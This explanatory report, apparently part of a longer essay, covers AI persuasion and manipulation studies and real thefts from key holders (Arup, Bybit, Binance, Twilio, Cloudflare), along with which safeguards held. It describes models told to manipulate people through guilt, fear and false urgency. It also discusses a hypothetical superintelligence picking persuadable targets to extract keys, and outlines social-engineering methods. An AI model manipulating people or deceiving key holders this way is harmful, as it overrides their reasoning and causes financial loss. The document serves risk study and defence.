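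AI has also got people to donate small sums. In the 2026 experiments with canvassers, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may not hold at higher stakes.

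*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studies manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model pursued a hidden goal in a conversation about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

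Afterwards, participants could take actions they believed were real. People who had talked to the AI about policy were more willing to sign a petition than those who had read the cards, but not detectably more willing to donate. In the investment task, people who had talked to the AI were more willing to risk bonus money on their chosen strategy. In the health task, the AI had no detectable effect on either action tested. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

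In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate people and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers must measure separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often those tactics succeed.

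### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2026) uses the study's methods to test its own models. Its safety rules include an exploratory warning level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The risk ratings at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation.

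Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model runs an influence campaign. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models, and because its targets are simulated people. The DeepMind study used real people, but none had a job that required them to refuse.

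### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

This evidence could mean that a listener's interests and suspicion set a limit on persuasion that skill cannot overcome. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) cite theories of communication that predict such hard psychological limits. The quiz fits this view, since people with money at stake kept most of their right answers and grew warier of Claude after resisting it.

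Training can apparently make people harder for an AI to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. In the three-of-five scheme, the same reduction would cut each holder's chance of being fooled from 50% to 37%, and the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 26%. But the experiment did not involve keys, and its result was barely statistically significant.

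Human performance is a poor guide to the limit of persuasion. Someone who had seen only the debaters, who barely improved with coaching, might have put the limit at about ten points, but the AI reached 13. People can protect their own interests only against requests they recognise as harmful, so they have to rely on suspicion and checking to guard against a false story.

The view that persuasion has a ceiling would be hard to defend if stronger models regularly persuaded trained, forewarned staff to hand over something even though doing so seriously harmed them. It would also be weaker if a model limited to writing as much and as fast as a human were clearly more persuasive than the best human persuaders, because that would show that persuasive skill could still improve.

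However, today's systems may reveal little about a superintelligence, which could choose among many targets and learn from each failure. The experiments mostly assigned listeners at random and measured the average effect, but an attacker can look for the most persuadable person. Individual quiz takers followed Claude's advice between 10% and 100% of the time, although chance explains part of that spread because each person answered only ten questions. An attacker that loses one person's trust can also move on to someone who has never heard from it, unless the first person warns others.

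Learning from past conversations has so far brought small gains. This is only weak evidence against the second reading, because the method could pick the best of several drafts but couldn't devise a new approach.

The second reading would be impossible to refute if nothing about present systems could count as evidence against it. If it is right, newer models should at least get better at obtaining things people have good reason to withhold, especially when researchers let them choose targets and try again. None of these experiments tested for that improvement, but if several generations of models failed to show it while advancing rapidly in other fields, the case for a superhuman persuader would be much weaker.

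## Real thefts and attempts, and which safeguards held

The people deceived in real thefts had something to lose, unlike those in most of the experiments. In the first four cases below, the attackers got authorized people or machines to pay or sign for them. There is no evidence that they ever obtained a victim's cryptographic key. The two phishing attacks from 2022 show what happened when a safeguard did not depend on employees spotting the deception.

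| Case | Who was deceived | What the attackers gained | Reported role of AI in the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | A finance employee | 15 payments | Imitated colleagues' faces and voices |
| $129 million indictment, 2024–2026 | Accounting staff at many companies | Payments | Imitated chief executives' voices and sometimes faces |
| Bybit, 2025 | A supplier's developer and three signers | Genuine signatures on a false transaction | None |
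| Binance, 2026 | Two engineers | Use of a signing service | None |
| Twilio, 2022 | Several employees | Passwords, then customer data | None |
| Cloudflare, 2022 | Three employees | Passwords, but no access | None |

### Payments ordered by false executives

Arup, a British design and engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about $26 million) to fraudsters in January 2024. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office made 15 transfers after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but discovered the fraud only when he later checked with head office.

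Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the deepfake videos in advance from YouTube footage, and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim, according to HKFP, a Hong Kong news site. AI therefore supplied the faces and voices but, unlike the AI caller in the telephone experiment, could not answer questions. Prakash suggests asking a suspicious caller to turn sideways or pick up a pencil, and a recording would have failed either test.

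The employee had authority to make payments but did not hold a cryptographic key, and Arup said the attackers had compromised none of its internal systems. Encryption could not have helped, because an authorized person sent the instructions. The employee uncovered the fraud by checking with head office, but only after the money had gone.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people over an alleged larger fraud of the same kind, the theft of $129 million. "Super intelligence" here means software that imitates voices and faces, which news reports call AI, not the hypothetical system that writers on AI risk discuss. When the department announced the charges in November, the three were awaiting extradition from Spain and Britain, and no court had tested the allegations.

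ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An email that seemed to come from the chief executive asked an employee, often in accounting, for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to imitate the executive and told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. Another member of the group posed as the lawyer and told the employee where to send the money. An employee could easily have mistaken the lawyer for independent confirmation. One defendant allegedly played lawyers from a handwritten script, so people did at least some of the persuading.

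WADK's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* reports the losses the indictment lists for six victims. They average about $5.3 million, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about two dozen companies account for the $129 million total. The group allegedly targeted thousands, so only about one in a hundred may have paid. That share could be higher if prosecutors listed the largest losses.

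These cases don't show how much AI added to the fraudsters' success. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scams with traceable links to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for others. But large, well-organised gangs can more easily afford AI tools, and might have stolen more than others even without them.

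### Bybit: three signers and one false screen

Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, even though three people had to approve each transfer from it. Each signer had a separate key on a separate device. If the signers had erred independently, the thieves would have had to fool them one at a time.

The thieves instead attacked Safe, the company whose website Bybit's signers used to prepare and review transactions. Investigators working for Bybit and Safe found that the thieves had taken over a Safe developer's computer, apparently after tricking the developer into running a malicious program. The thieves used this access to change the website's code so that it behaved differently for Bybit's signers.

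The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the code sent their devices a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves controlled. The devices could show this transaction only as technical data that is hard to interpret, and all three signers approved it.

NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that a signer's browser also sends Safe's service the transaction details and the approving signature, and the service stores both. All three signers therefore relied on one company for both the transaction they saw and the one they signed.

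One deception fooled all three signers, so the threshold scheme failed even though nobody stole or forged a key. This is the case in the earlier calculation where several holders are no safer than one. A separate system that translated the transaction into plain language could have exposed the fraud, if the signers had read its output and the attackers had not altered it too.

Deloitte Tohmatsu found other recent attacks in which thieves tampered with the screens or programs that prepared transactions rather than attacking the signing keys. No published investigation of the Bybit theft reports that AI deceived the developer or the signers.

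### Binance: using the key without seeing it

On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and linked the attack to TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft (Markovic, 2026, *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*). North Korea rejected the accusation.

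Binance (2026) traces the preparations to June, when an engineer on its wallet team searched for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. But the attackers had already learned his role and identified colleagues who worked on the wallets.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job site, where his profile mentioned Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes two interviews. In the first, a supposed recruiter shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the engineer was told to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. The assignment contained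 malware that Binance's security tools failed to detect.

On October 20, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers, one belonging to the engineer they had targeted in June and the other to another wallet engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token, a digital credential that let them install a program on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used it to reach the signing service.

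The service signed the attackers' transactions even though they had not gone through Binance's normal withdrawal process. Five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers in four minutes. The attackers also used the service to authorize their own program to move money from an Ethereum wallet. That authorization remained valid after Binance suspended withdrawals, so the transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

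Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The Ethereum wallet used multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold part of a key and sign together without ever assembling it. This threshold scheme left no complete key to steal, but the attackers requested signatures through the signing service, and the machines produced them. Without a single key, Binance's staff also had to develop a special procedure to cancel the attackers' permission, which slowed the response.

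The engineer who took the fake interview had no reported authority over the wallets. The attackers needed only his computer, which they used to reach colleagues with more access. An organisation that counts only its official key holders will miss some of the people an attacker can use. The attack also combined manipulation with software exploits, and an AI could do the same.

AI was the bait in June, and the attackers misused an internal AI tool in October. But neither Muncaster nor The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that AI deceived the engineers. Deloitte Tohmatsu notes that state-backed hackers have used AI-generated videos against cryptocurrency businesses, so AI may have played some part, though fake job interviews are an old technique and don't require it.

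These details come mainly from Binance's initial investigation. The company first pointed to one engineer's laptop, then four days later described attacks on three engineers' computers. By late November it had hired three outside firms to review its security, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026).

An alert about large transfers worked, but only after the first money had left. In June, Deloitte Tohmatsu had recommended usage limits, extra approvals and automatic suspension to protect against a breach at a supplier. The same measures could have reduced the loss from a compromised engineer's computer. A limit on how much a service will sign in an hour works even if every employee believes the attacker, unless one of them can raise it.

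### Phishing that hardware security keys stopped

The clearest success for a safeguard came in the summer of 2022. Attackers texted links to fake company login pages to employees of Twilio, which provides messaging services to businesses, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. Both companies published accounts that August, Twilio in its *Incident Report* and Cloudflare in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it*.

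Some Twilio employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to reach internal systems. Twilio eventually counted 209 affected business customers. The attackers also registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, the company's app for generating login codes.

At least 76 Cloudflare employees received similar messages, and three entered their passwords. The attackers tried those passwords but could not log in, because Cloudflare required every employee to use a hardware security key. About 4% of recipients had given up a password, close to the click rate for generic phishing in Braunschweig, so Cloudflare's protection did not depend on unusually suspicious staff.

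The fake page also asked for a login code, the short number that many companies require in addition to a password. A person can type such a code into any page, and an attacker can then enter it on the real site before it expires, but Cloudflare's employees did not have these codes.

A hardware security key ties each login to a website's address. When an employee registers the device with a site, the device creates a pair of keys for that address, gives the site the public key and keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a random number. The browser passes this to the device with the address of the page the employee is visiting, and the device signs only if it has a key for that address. The site then checks the signature.

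A fake page has a different address, so the device has no matching key and cannot produce the signature the attacker needs. Forwarding the real site's random number doesn't help, because the address still doesn't match. Reusing an old signature doesn't help either, because every login uses a new number. If the cipher and the browser are sound, even an employee who trusts the fake page completely cannot give the attacker a valid login, and making the page more persuasive would not change that.

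Hardware security keys protect only the login. Cloudflare found that the fake page could also deliver software for controlling a computer remotely, though none of its employees reached that step. An attacker who takes over a computer after its owner has logged in can use the open session. A key would also not have stopped Arup's employee from making payments he believed were legitimate.

Bybit's signers also used hardware devices, but securing a payment is harder than securing a login. A login device needs to match a website's address, which software can do reliably. A signing device can't determine which payment its owner intends, so the owner has to check.

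Cloudflare's account is good evidence that the hardware keys worked, because the attackers had working passwords and failed at the step that required a key. The comparison with Twilio is weaker evidence, because the two companies differed in other ways too. Twilio later issued hardware security keys to all its employees.

### How reporting distorts the evidence

Successful thefts are much more likely to become public than failed ones. Binance, unusually, disclosed that it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but that count leaves out messages that employees ignored and didn't report. Victims may also stay quiet, and the first reports of Arup's loss did not name the company. Public cases therefore can't show how often key holders give in.

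They also show little about how often AI is involved. A victim may never learn that AI wrote a message or helped prepare an interview, so the lack of reported AI use in the Bybit and Binance cases is weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it.

Thieves often go after keys and the systems around them. Deloitte Tohmatsu cites data from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, on $2.87 billion stolen in about 150 incidents in 2025. Attacks on keys, wallets, privileged access and the screens people use accounted for 76% of the money, and program flaws for 12%. Excluding the Bybit theft, the first category still accounted for about half of the losses. But this category includes both deception and other failures, such as weak access controls, so the share due to manipulation alone is unknown.

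People ran all the attacks described here, and none involved an AI deciding on its own to deceive a key holder. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence about whether an AI could plan and carry out such a theft without human help.
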